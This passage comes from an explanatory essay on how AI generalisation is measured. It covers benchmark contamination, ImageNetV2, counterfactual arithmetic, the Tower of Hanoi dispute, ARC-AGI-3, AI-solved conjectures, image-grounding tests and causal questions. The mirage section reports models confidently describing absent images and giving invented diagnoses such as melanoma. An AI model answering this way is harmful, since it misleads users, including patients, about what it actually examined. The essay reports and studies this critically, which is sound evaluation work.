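| The rules | A sum in base 9 | A method that works only in base ten |
| Length | A sum of two 40-digit numbers | A stored table of short sums |
| A problem nobody has solved | An open conjecture about whole numbers | Recall of any existing answer |

A system can succeed on new material but fail under new rules. EQUATION can predict how far an object falls in any number of seconds, including times nobody has measured, but it gets every fall on the Moon wrong. A claim that a model "generalises" therefore means little without a description of how the new cases differ from the old ones.

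### New compared with what?

Someone who trains an image classifier on a fixed collection can check whether a test image is in it. Outsiders can't do this for most language models because the training data are secret. The data are also so vast that even a problem written for a twin test probably closely resembles some already in them.

Testers look for indirect signs that a model has trained on the test questions. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) reports that people did better on the 2025 AIME mathematics exam than on the 2024 one, while AI models did worse. If the 2025 exam was easier, the most likely explanation is that the models had trained on the 2024 one.

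A model's written reasoning can also suggest that it trained on a benchmark's material. ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks that represent coloured grids as grids of digits. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3 wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. These matched the benchmark's colour code, although the prompt included neither the code nor the benchmark's name. The model had evidently trained on a good deal of ARC-AGI material.

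The test puzzles were private, so Gemini 3 probably hadn't seen them. But the Foundation says a developer can make private puzzles familiar by having a model invent similar ones, solve them, check the solutions by computer and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, any new puzzle of the same type will resemble some the model has practised on. The Foundation believes something like this happened with the first two versions of ARC-AGI, whether or not developers intended it.

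### Building ImageNet again

Image classifiers give cleaner evidence because researchers know what the classifiers were trained on. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original procedure to build a second test set, now known as ImageNetV2. They took 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid workers the same labelling instructions. Accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2% for the model with the best original score, and from 56.5% to 44.0% for AlexNet, which won the 2012 contest.

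To find out why, they split the drop into three parts. Let S be the old test and D the whole population of images that the old procedure could have produced. Let S′ and D′ be the same for the new test, and let A be a model's accuracy. Then

A(S) − A(S′) = [A(S) − A(D)] + [A(D) − A(D′)] + [A(D′) − A(S′)]

The first bracket is how much the model benefited from years of tuning to the old test. The second is how much harder the new kind of image is, and the third is luck in drawing the new sample. With 10,000 images, luck accounts for about one percentage point at most. If tuning were the cause, the newest models should have lost the most, because their developers had the most old results to learn from. In fact they lost slightly less. Across all the models, the results followed

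new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

so each point gained on the old test was worth 1.11 points on the new one. That leaves the images. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest of their candidate images, the original scores came back almost exactly. A drop equal to about five years of progress had come from small differences in how workers chose photographs.

Scores fell on images from other sources too. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt recreated ImageNet by choosing web images from their captions alone, and models trained on ImageNet did significantly worse on the new version. They attribute this to people preferring stereotypical examples when they pick images by looking at them. On ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, accuracy fell by 40% to 45%.

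The order of the models was much more stable. In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested this with a dataset as different from ImageNet as they could make it. It matches ImageNet's size, with 1,000 categories of 1,000 images each, but shares none of its categories, and a program assigned the labels from captions, with many mistakes. They trained nine well-known network designs on it from scratch, with an equal tuning budget for each. The nine ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, so on both datasets the best design classified about one and a half times as many images correctly as the worst.

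### What a ranking can say

Hardt concludes from results like these that the reliable result of a benchmark is its ranking of models. The evidence is strong for image classifiers with clearly different scores, but weaker near the top, where the first and fourth models on the old ImageNet test tied on the new one. Freiesleben and Zezulka add that rankings stay mostly the same under different scoring rules.

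Language models are a harder case because their developers have prepared them for different tests. *Train-before-test* is a proposed remedy that gives every model the same practice on a task before comparing them. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version that needs no separate training data. This version made model rankings on two related mathematics tests, GSM8K and MathQA, agree much more closely, so unequal preparation had caused part of the original disagreement.

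Even a perfectly stable ranking is weak evidence of understanding. A class in which nobody understands chemistry still has a best and a worst student, and the order may well be the same on the next exam. ImageNot is even less relevant to understanding, because Salaudeen and Hardt retrained every network. Their result shows that some designs learn better than others regardless of the images, but not what a network trained on ImageNet knows. They warn against extending it to scores presented as measures of a model's capabilities.

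### Changing the rules

Base 9 uses only the digits 0 to 8, and a 1 in the second column from the right stands for nine instead of ten. In 35 + 48, the right-hand column adds up to thirteen, which is one nine and four left over, so the last digit is 4 and the carry is 1. Then 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 84, whereas in base ten it would be 83. A model that has learned how carrying works can adjust to the new base, while one that has mostly absorbed examples of ordinary addition will tend to answer 83.

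In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues gave language models familiar tasks with one rule changed, such as addition in other bases. They also checked that the models had grasped the change, for instance by asking for the number after a given one (in base 9, 20 follows 18). Accuracy fell consistently and substantially under the new rules, even though the models understood the instructions, according to the summary of this result in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023).

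This suggests that part of those models' skill at addition was tied to base ten. Most people would also be slower and less accurate in base nine, because they have practised base ten all their lives, so a drop alone doesn't distinguish a model from a person. The size of the drop is more informative, as is whether practice or extra time removes it. These results are for models from 2023, and later ones may have been trained on the published tests.

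### The dispute over longer puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple kept the rules of a puzzle fixed and made the puzzle longer. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. The team tested models that reason at length before answering and counterparts that don't.

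The ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on the smallest puzzles but did worse on medium ones. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to almost zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution procedure in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities.

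*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, blamed the experiment. Listing the moves for Tower of Hanoi takes about ten tokens per move, so a model limited to 64,000 tokens runs out of space at around 12 or 13 disks. Some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. In another puzzle, River Crossing, actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the test marked models wrong for not solving it. Lawsen also asked models for a short program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, and they nearly always succeeded, though he ran few trials.

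The objection about impossible puzzles was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those puzzles in a revision, along with Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But lack of space can't explain the failures at eight disks, because the full list of moves needs only about 2,550 tokens and the first mistake typically came around move 40.

Another possible explanation is that even a tiny chance of error at each step will ruin a long answer. Lawsen rejects this argument because it assumes that models can't recognise their own limits and adapt to them. The explanation also fits the results badly. If a model solves 95% of five-disk puzzles and its error rate per move stays the same, it should still solve about 66% of eight-disk ones. The models did far worse, so they must have made more mistakes per move as the puzzle grew.

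Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for the Hanoi solution a few moves at a time to keep each answer short, and the model still failed at around eight disks. On River Crossing, they used only solvable puzzles. Gemini easily solved the puzzle with three pairs and a two-person boat, which the models in Apple's study had mostly failed, and even one with 100 pairs and a four-person boat.

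The 100-pair puzzle is easier than it sounds, because two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back, repeatedly, for a total of 197 crossings. Gemini had the most trouble with puzzles that had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. Solution length is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, and the failures of one set of models on one puzzle don't establish a limit on reasoning models in general.

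The Hanoi failures remain, and newer models may fail in the same way. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), which evaluated models including GPT-5 Pro on nine families of puzzles, also reports a sharp collapse in performance as disks are added. A model that can write the program but can't carry out the moves is like someone who knows how to do long division but makes mistakes when doing it. However, Lawsen's program is weak evidence of understanding, because the standard solution is in many programming textbooks. A better test would be to ask a model for a program that solves a variant, such as one in which disks may move only between neighbouring pegs, and then for the moves of a version small enough to write out.

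### ARC-AGI and the game without instructions

In 2019 the computer scientist François Chollet proposed measuring a system's intelligence by how efficiently it acquires new skills, rather than by how well it does any one task. By that standard, a program that beats Go champions after millions of practice games might be less intelligent than a person who plays decently after ten. He designed the first ARC-AGI benchmark around this definition. Its puzzles have the same format as those in ConceptARC, which is based on it, and each has its own rule.

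The best entry in a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did badly until late 2024, when models trained to reason at length made rapid progress. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, takes people about ten times as long per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the benchmark's annual contest rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

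ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games without instructions. A player has to discover what the controls do, how the game works and what counts as winning. People can solve every game. The score depends on how few actions a player needs compared with people, so blind trial and error scores poorly. To check this, the designers ran up to a million random actions and required that these never beat a level beyond the first.

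| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models | Under 1% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September scores are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the organisation's November scores in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves its earlier reasoning, and condenses it when it gets long. The 99.9% score belongs to both the model and the harness, which is the software that connects a model to a test. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the harness alone. That goes too far, because a better memory doesn't contain the rules of any game, so the model still had to work them out.

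The scores at different levels of effort support this reading. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort. In the adapted setup, it was at least 98% at both levels. The standard setup therefore measures, in large part, how well a model can resume its own reasoning from notes. It is a fair way to compare models, since all of them face the same handicap. The adapted setup is closer to how people play, because people remember what they were thinking a move ago.

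Low scores could also mislead because of this gap. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that no leading model had got past the first level of one game in the official setup. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was preserved.

GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and it wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games in a compact notation of its own. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, accepts that this is impressive. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he says the key question is how robust the ability is, and complains that outsiders know little about how the system works. It is also unclear how new the games were. Developers had six months to train on games of this type, so the genre may have been familiar even though the test games are not public.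 Faisal reports that the winner of a separate ARC-AGI-3 contest scored 72.56% with a system that runs offline. A score in the seventies may therefore not require a leading general-purpose model, though the contest's conditions may have differed.

### Problems nobody had solved

Unsolved problems can test generalisation even when a model's training data is secret, because no solution exists for the model to have seen. In 2026, AI systems solved several famous ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture. According to this decades-old conjecture, if no single link is the only connection between two parts of a network, one can choose loops that together run along every link exactly twice.

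In October, an AI from OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a logic problem, takes exponential time to solve. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) notes that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of a second refutation without human input. Researchers had built many results on the assumption that the hypothesis was true, so a model that repeated what it had read would have given the wrong answer.

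A model could not have produced these proofs by recalling a finished solution. Luck is also implausible, since every step of a long proof has to be right. The model may have assembled them from known techniques, but mathematicians do that too. On the ability account of understanding, the proofs are far stronger evidence than any benchmark average, at least for the areas of mathematics concerned. They also strengthen the reply to Block, because they did not come from a table of stored answers.

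Some still hesitate to call this understanding, partly because mathematics differs from other subjects. A computer can check a proof, which gives a model exact feedback in training and lets it discard failed attempts. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that today's reasoning models do well where they have both such feedback and plenty of background knowledge, and Marcus likewise expects their best results in subjects where answers can be checked. The Foundation also says that human reasoning is not bound by knowledge of a subject, which is hard to accept, since a person who knew no graph theory would have had little hope of proving the cycle double cover conjecture. Still, success in mathematics is limited evidence of how well a model would do at, say, giving advice on a lawsuit.

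Announcements of solved problems also omit how many problems the model attempted. A model that solved five of the ten open problems it attempted would produce the same headlines as one that solved five of 10,000. Both would have remarkable ability, but the first would be much more reliable.

A deeper objection is that a proof is correct however the model found it. Defenders of the causal and internal-representation accounts want to know whether the model grasps *why* the result holds. A tester could look for evidence by removing one of the theorem's conditions and asking which step of the proof now fails, or by asking for a simpler proof, like the one human researchers produced for the Exponential Time Hypothesis within days. Someone who thinks understanding requires contact with the world may still be unconvinced, though it is unclear what such contact would add in pure mathematics.

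### From the test to the patient

A model can also do well on new cases by itself but fail to help the people who use it. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with 1,298 people. Each participant read medical scenarios, named a condition that might explain the symptoms, and decided what to do, such as calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while the rest used any source they liked.

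When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who didn't use them. Participants often left out important details, and often failed to pick the right suggestion when a model made it. Neither scores on medical exam questions nor tests in which another program played the patient predicted how well people would do with the models.

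The models had most of the medical knowledge they needed for these cases, but the exam scores could not measure whether a patient would give them enough information to use it. An ability profile would predict a model's own answers to new questions better than an average does, but a profile based only on questions put directly to the model would also have missed this problem. The models were from 2024 and the participants were acting out someone else's illness, so the exact figures may not apply to a worried person using a current model.

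## Multimodal evidence: does the model use what it is shown

Many AI models accept images as well as text, and developers test them with questions such as "Is there a fracture in this X-ray?" A model could answer correctly from the question alone, so a right answer doesn't by itself show that the model examined the X-ray.

*Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design of a model that answers questions about images. A neural network called a vision encoder turns small patches of the image into lists of numbers, and a learned step converts these into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the converted patches with the question and writes its answer as usual.

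By that stage it has normally learned a great deal from text, and further training may do little to make it use the images. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why. Suppose 90% of the X-rays that come with the fracture question show a fracture. Training penalises a model for giving the right answer a low probability. A model that reads every X-ray perfectly has an average penalty of 0 bits. One that ignores the X-rays and always puts the chance of a fracture at 90% has a penalty of only about 0.47 bits, and if 99% of the X-rays showed a fracture, it could get this down to 0.08. In general, the gap between the best model that uses the image and the best one that doesn't is

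H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

where A is the answer, Q the question and V the image. H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer, and I is the information the image adds once the question is known. When I is small, a model can do well in training without looking. It can also do well on a test, since always answering "yes" scores 90%. The value of the images varies enormously. Across ten subject areas, Ahmed and colleagues found that they raised accuracy by anything from 1.2 to 77.3 percentage points.

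### Remove, swap or contradict the image

The basic test is to change the image but keep the question, and see whether the answer changes. For the question "What colour is this banana?", a tester can remove the photograph, swap it for one of something else, or show a blue banana. A model that relies on the typical colour of bananas instead of the image will answer "yellow" every time.

*Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) compares the original image with five alternatives: a plain grey image, a version cut into squares and scrambled, no image, a similar-looking image with a different right answer, and a damaged copy. The similar-looking image is the hardest test, because a model can't answer correctly just by recognising the general type of picture.

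A test that only removes the image can be misleading. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) tested SmolVLM, a small model, on choosing driving actions from pictures of the road. Removing the picture changed the model's choice 90% of the time, but replacing the road with a grey rectangle left the choice unchanged 90% of the time. The choice therefore depended on having an image, but hardly on what the image showed. Another model in the study, Kimi K3, made a different choice for 79% of pictures when it saw the same picture again, so a changed choice after the image is altered is weak evidence that this model used the image.

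Average scores can hide how often swapping an image changes whether a model answers correctly. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 X-ray questions right with the proper images and 60 right with images from other questions. The proper image may have helped on ten questions and harmed on none, or helped on 25 and harmed on 15. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) therefore counts the questions where the image helped separately from those where it harmed.

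### Answers about images nobody supplied

In the best-known study of missing images, *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about images, in 20 categories, and sent them to leading models without the images. When asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini-3-Pro replied that it was a Texas plate, BYR 3342. When asked what tissue was on a microscope slide, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle.

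Asadi and colleagues call such an answer a *mirage*. On average, the models produced mirages in over 60% of cases. With a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to 90–100% for most models. GPT-5 counted the mirages by checking only whether a reply mentioned a missing image or expressed doubt, so a short, confident guess counted even if it described nothing.

The errors could still be dangerous. The team asked Gemini-3-Pro for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of medical image, telling it each time that an image was attached when none was. It diagnosed diseases far more often than it reported a normal result, and its diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could get a frightening diagnosis from a model that never saw the photograph.

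Next, the team ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images or videos. Without them, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. The three medical benchmarks tended to be the easiest to answer this way.

Asadi and colleagues tested how far guessing could go by training a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, with the X-rays removed. On held-out questions, this "super-guesser" beat every leading model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. But it had trained on the benchmark's own style of question, and the radiologists presumably hadn't. The result shows that many of ReXVQA's answers can be guessed from the text of the questions, but not that the other models got their scores this way.

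*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends that, before releasing any benchmark, designers train a model to guess its answers without the images. They divide the questions into several parts, train the model on all but one, and test it on the part left out. This exposes patterns that an ordinary test without images misses because today's models may not have learned them yet.

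Many benchmark designers tell a model that the image is missing, ask it to guess, and remove the questions it gets right. Asadi and colleagues tried this with only one model, GPT-5.1, and its accuracy on all three benchmarks was lower than when nobody mentioned the missing image. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did worse in 23 subjects and better in five. They suggest that a model behaving as if it had an image draws on hidden patterns that it doesn't use when guessing openly. Alternatively, the instruction to guess may make a model more cautious or less thorough. Either way, designers who rely on open guessing will leave in many questions that a model can answer without the image.

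### What the mirage score leaves out

The 70% to 80% figure is an average of *mirage scores*. A mirage score is a model's accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them. If a model gets 45% without images and 60% with them, its mirage score is 45/60, or 75%.

This seems to say that three-quarters of its success had nothing to do with images. But if each question has four options, guessing alone would get 25%. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) subtracts the chance score c from both figures:

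corrected score = (accuracy without images − c) / (accuracy with images − c)

For this model, the corrected ratio is (45 − 25)/(60 − 25), or 0.57. The correction can make a much larger difference. For one small model, the uncorrected ratios on BLINK and the multiple-choice part of MathVerse were nearly equal, at 0.83 and 0.85. The corrected ratios were 0.27 and 0.66, so the images mattered far more on BLINK.

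Asadi and colleagues' own counts show the same effect. MicroVQA is a test about microscope images, and with five options per question chance is 20%:

| Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 0.47 | 0.25 |

Gemini-3-Pro, the model that did best with the images, also depended on them most. On MicroVQA, it scored 32.1% without images, and the images added 36.7 points. This conflicts with the study's claim that the models' accuracy without images was always greater than the amount the images added. Perhaps the counts come from a different run.

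Where the claim is true, it may mean little. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about medical scans, so a model that guessed at random without the scans would score about 50%. Even if it answered every question correctly with the scans, its score would rise by only about 50 points.

### Filtering with B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues' remedy, B-Clean, removes every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without its image. The models then take what is left of the test with the images. The team applied it to three benchmarks, with these changes in accuracy:

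| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |

Gemini-3-Pro stayed first on all three. On the first two, the other models changed places, which Asadi and colleagues take as a sign that guessing had inflated the original rankings. However, the new gaps are only 1.1 and 2.0 points, and with so few questions the margin of error on each is about six points, so the new order could easily be due to chance.

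The filter also removes many good questions. If three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³). So B-Clean would remove nearly half of a benchmark like MicroVQA even if the wording of its questions contained no clues to the answers.

The remaining questions are also a biased sample. All three models got them wrong without the image, and the wording of some probably points to a wrong answer. That may be why GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the filtered MicroVQA, when random guessing would get about 20%. Asadi and colleagues advise using the filtered scores only to compare the models used for the filtering.

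### A missing image and an ignored image

None of this proves that models ignore images when they have them. A doctor who is told only that a patient has a fever and a productive cough should answer "pneumonia" on an exam that requires an answer, but she would still look at an X-ray if she had one. In the benchmark runs without images, the multiple-choice prompts also required an answer. They told the models to select exactly one option, so declining would have broken the instructions.

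*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models use images by asking medical journal questions with and without them. Clinicians had agreed that nobody could answer these 175 questions without the image. GPT-5 got 66.3% right with the images and 37.7% without them, well above the 20% expected from guessing. GPT-4o scored 3.4% without images because it usually refused to answer, which is the more sensible response even though it lowers the score.

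For 40 questions, Gu, Fu and colleagues swapped the image for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they interpret as a sign that models rely on shallow associations between images and answers. But the 51.7% accuracy is also good evidence that GPT-5 used the images. It had picked the original answer 83.3% of the time, so if it had ignored the swap, it could have matched the new answer at most 16.7% of the time. The new image must therefore have led it to switch to the new answer on at least roughly 35% of the questions. The team acknowledges that the replacement images may also have been harder to read.

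Images that contradict expectations give more detailed evidence of whether a model uses what it is shown. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered images of familiar things, for instance by giving a dog a fifth leg or a three-stripe shoe logo a fourth stripe. Five leading models of early 2025 answered every question about the unaltered images correctly but averaged 17% at counting on the altered ones. About three-quarters of their answers on the altered images matched the normal version. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test of this type, in which GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on ordinary images to 46.7% on altered ones, although the prompts deliberately reminded it of what is normal.

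A model that answers "four" when asked how many legs a five-legged dog has in a picture has still used the image, because it needed the image to identify the animal as a dog. But it seems to have taken the number of legs from memory. This could also explain a result in *Seeing without Looking* (2026), where models dropped to near chance without images but lost surprisingly little accuracy when the testers blacked out or blurred much of each image. A rough impression may be enough for a model to identify the subject, and it can then answer from general knowledge. That gives the right answer for most photographs of dogs, so ordinary accuracy scores won't reveal it.

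The habit of answering without an image is also fairly easy to train away. Ordinary training data contain no missing images, so models have no examples of how to respond to one. Ahmed and colleagues trained models on examples with blank or wrong images, where the right response was to decline. The share of mirages on such images fell from between 45% and 88%, depending on the model, to between 3% and 18%. Most of the remaining mirages came from wrong images of the right type, such as another patient's scan. However, models sometimes declined valid images too, in 3.5% to 25% of cases across four training runs of one model. A low mirage rate is therefore weak evidence that a model sees well, since the model may only have learned when to decline.

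### Two ways to produce a mirage

Ben-Levi and colleagues think that two processes cause mirages. In one, which they call *textual bias*, the model works out a likely answer from the question and ignores visual information. In the other, *spurious images*, it forms something like a false picture internally and answers from that. If they are right, removing clues from the wording of questions would prevent only the mirages caused by textual bias.

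They looked for signs of mirages inside two open models that did have the image. They labelled an answer "mirage-like" if the model gave the same answer in similar words when the image was removed, and "non-mirage-like" if it then said it couldn't answer. They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict the label from the model's internal activity. To stop the probes from relying on topic or wording, they trained them on pairs of answers about the same image, produced by slightly different phrasings of one question.

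On VQA-RAD, these probes were right 75% of the time for one model and 72% for the other, when guessing would give 50%. A classifier given only the words of the answers was right 62% and 59% of the time. Probes that compared a model's activity with and without the image reached 97%, which is less impressive because the labels themselves came from comparing answers with and without the image.

The evidence for two processes comes from differences between benchmarks. Mirages were easiest to detect on VQA-RAD, whose short questions contain few clues. GPT-5-mini classified 98% of the VQA-RAD questions that produced mirages as ones a person would need the image to answer, compared with 58% for MMMU-Pro and 50% for MedXpertQA. The team suggests that VQA-RAD's mirages are mostly spurious images, while the other benchmarks mix the two kinds, which would make them harder for a single probe to detect.

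That is plausible, but one check didn't support it. If mixing were the problem, probes trained separately on questions that do and don't need an image should have done better, and they didn't. The team's explanation is that models may need an image for different questions than people do. The labels are also uncertain, since a model can give the same answer twice by guessing well the first time and seeing the answer the second. Ben-Levi and colleagues present the two processes as a hypothesis and say testing it would require changing the models' internal activity.

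### The same problem as text and as an image

Testers can also give a model the same problem in different forms and check whether the answers agree. *Same Content, Different Answers* (Van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) presented identical content to models as text, as an image and as a mixture of the two. Models gave inconsistent answers even when they had read the words in the image correctly. Text colour and resolution affected accuracy, but font didn't. *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (2026) lists similar findings for several other kinds of model and material.

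If a model answers the text and image versions of a problem differently, its success depends partly on the problem's form. Matching answers are harder to interpret, because a picture of a written question contains every clue in its wording, and a model that reads well can use the same shortcut on both versions. *TokenSwap* (2026) makes such shortcuts more difficult to use by replacing some of the words in MMLU questions, an average of between four and five per question, with pictures of what they stand for.

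The most informative comparison also scores the model's reasons. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, give the full results of the experiments that Mitchell described with ConceptARC, the puzzles about changes to coloured grids. Models received each of the 480 puzzles as rows of numbers and, separately, as an image. They had to produce the final grid and state the rule. These are the results for models that could also write and run programs:

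| | Right grid, text | Right grid, image | Intended rule, image |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

People, who saw images, got 73% of the grids right. When given the grids as text, o3 looks slightly better than people, but the models' correct grids came with a wrong or unintended rule much more often than people's did. Around a fifth of people's rules were missing or too unclear to classify. Some unintended rules depended on the text format. One puzzle required removing the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the numbers that stood for their colours, and remove the first two. Those numbers were arbitrary, and someone looking at the picture wouldn't see them.

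With images, by contrast, all three models stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. They often misjudged the size of the grid, for example, so they could see what the change was but not carry it out. Some of the gap is probably because the models had to write their answers as rows of numbers, while people filled in a grid with an editing tool. Accuracy scores alone would therefore overestimate how well these models grasped the intended ideas in text and underestimate it in images. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better with images.

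### Seeing and understanding the world

In *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, Marcus takes Asadi and colleagues' mirage results to mean that these models don't understand the visual world. He expects jobs such as architecture and film editing to be safe from AI until someone invents entirely new techniques. The results don't support these conclusions. Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images, and GPT-5's answers to the swapped medical images show that at least one model did use them.

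For those who think words need contact with the world to have meaning, tests with swapped images provide relevant evidence that text-only scores do not. A photograph of a coconut looks as it does because of a real coconut. If a model's description changes appropriately when the coconut changes, its words depend on something outside language, at least on that occasion. But this is only modest evidence of understanding, because a program that only sorted photographs into "coconut" and "not coconut" would pass the test even if it had no information about coconuts being heavy or growing on trees.

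Failing an image test doesn't prove that a model's words lack a connection to the things they refer to. A blind person would fail the same test but still know what a coconut is, from touch or from other people.

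## Causal questions and tests for a coherent picture of a domain

Swapping a photograph tests whether a model's answer depends on the photograph, while a what-if question requires the model to say what depends on what. Under James Woodward's what-if test, a doctor who can explain a patient's fever should be able to say whether the patient would have had it without the infection.

A model can answer a familiar what-if question from memory, so testers either invent unfamiliar ones or check whether many answers fit together.

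### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels: *association* (which things tend to occur together), *intervention* (what would happen if someone changed something), and *counterfactuals* (what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people have an illness and doctors give a drug mostly to the severe cases:

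| | Took the drug | Recovered | Went without | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 320 (80%) |
| Severe cases | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |

How likely is recovery without the drug? Each level gives a different answer:

- **Association: 72%.** Of the 500 patients who went without the drug, 360 recovered. Only 290 of the 500 who took it did (58%), so the drug looks harmful.
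- **Intervention: 60%.** If doctors withheld the drug from everyone, 80% of the mild half and 40% of the severe half would recover. If everyone took it, the figure would be 70%, so the drug helps.
- **Counterfactual: 83%.** This is the chance that a patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered anyway. Without it, 80 of the 100 mild cases and 160 of the 400 severe cases who took it would have recovered, or 240 of the 290 who did.

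The general formula for the intervention is

P(y | do(x)) = Σ P(z) × P(y | x, z)

where x is the treatment, y the outcome and z the severity, and "do" means that someone imposes the treatment. The sum runs over the levels of severity. The formula works if severity is the only thing that influences both who gets the drug and who recovers, and if the drug doesn't affect severity.

The 83% figure depends on the further assumption that the drug never prevents a recovery. If the drug saves some patients and harms others, the same table is consistent with any figure from 24% to 83%. Even a flawless trial that recorded the same facts would not narrow this range, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) attributes language models' trouble with counterfactuals to a similar gap in their training data, which records what happened but not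 what would have happened.

### Causal parrots

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) starts from a theorem that correlational data cannot settle causal questions without further assumptions. Countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates, for example, but those figures alone can't show whether chocolate or wealth is responsible. The theorem seems to rule out causal reasoning in a model that only learns to predict text, but training text contains many statements about causes.

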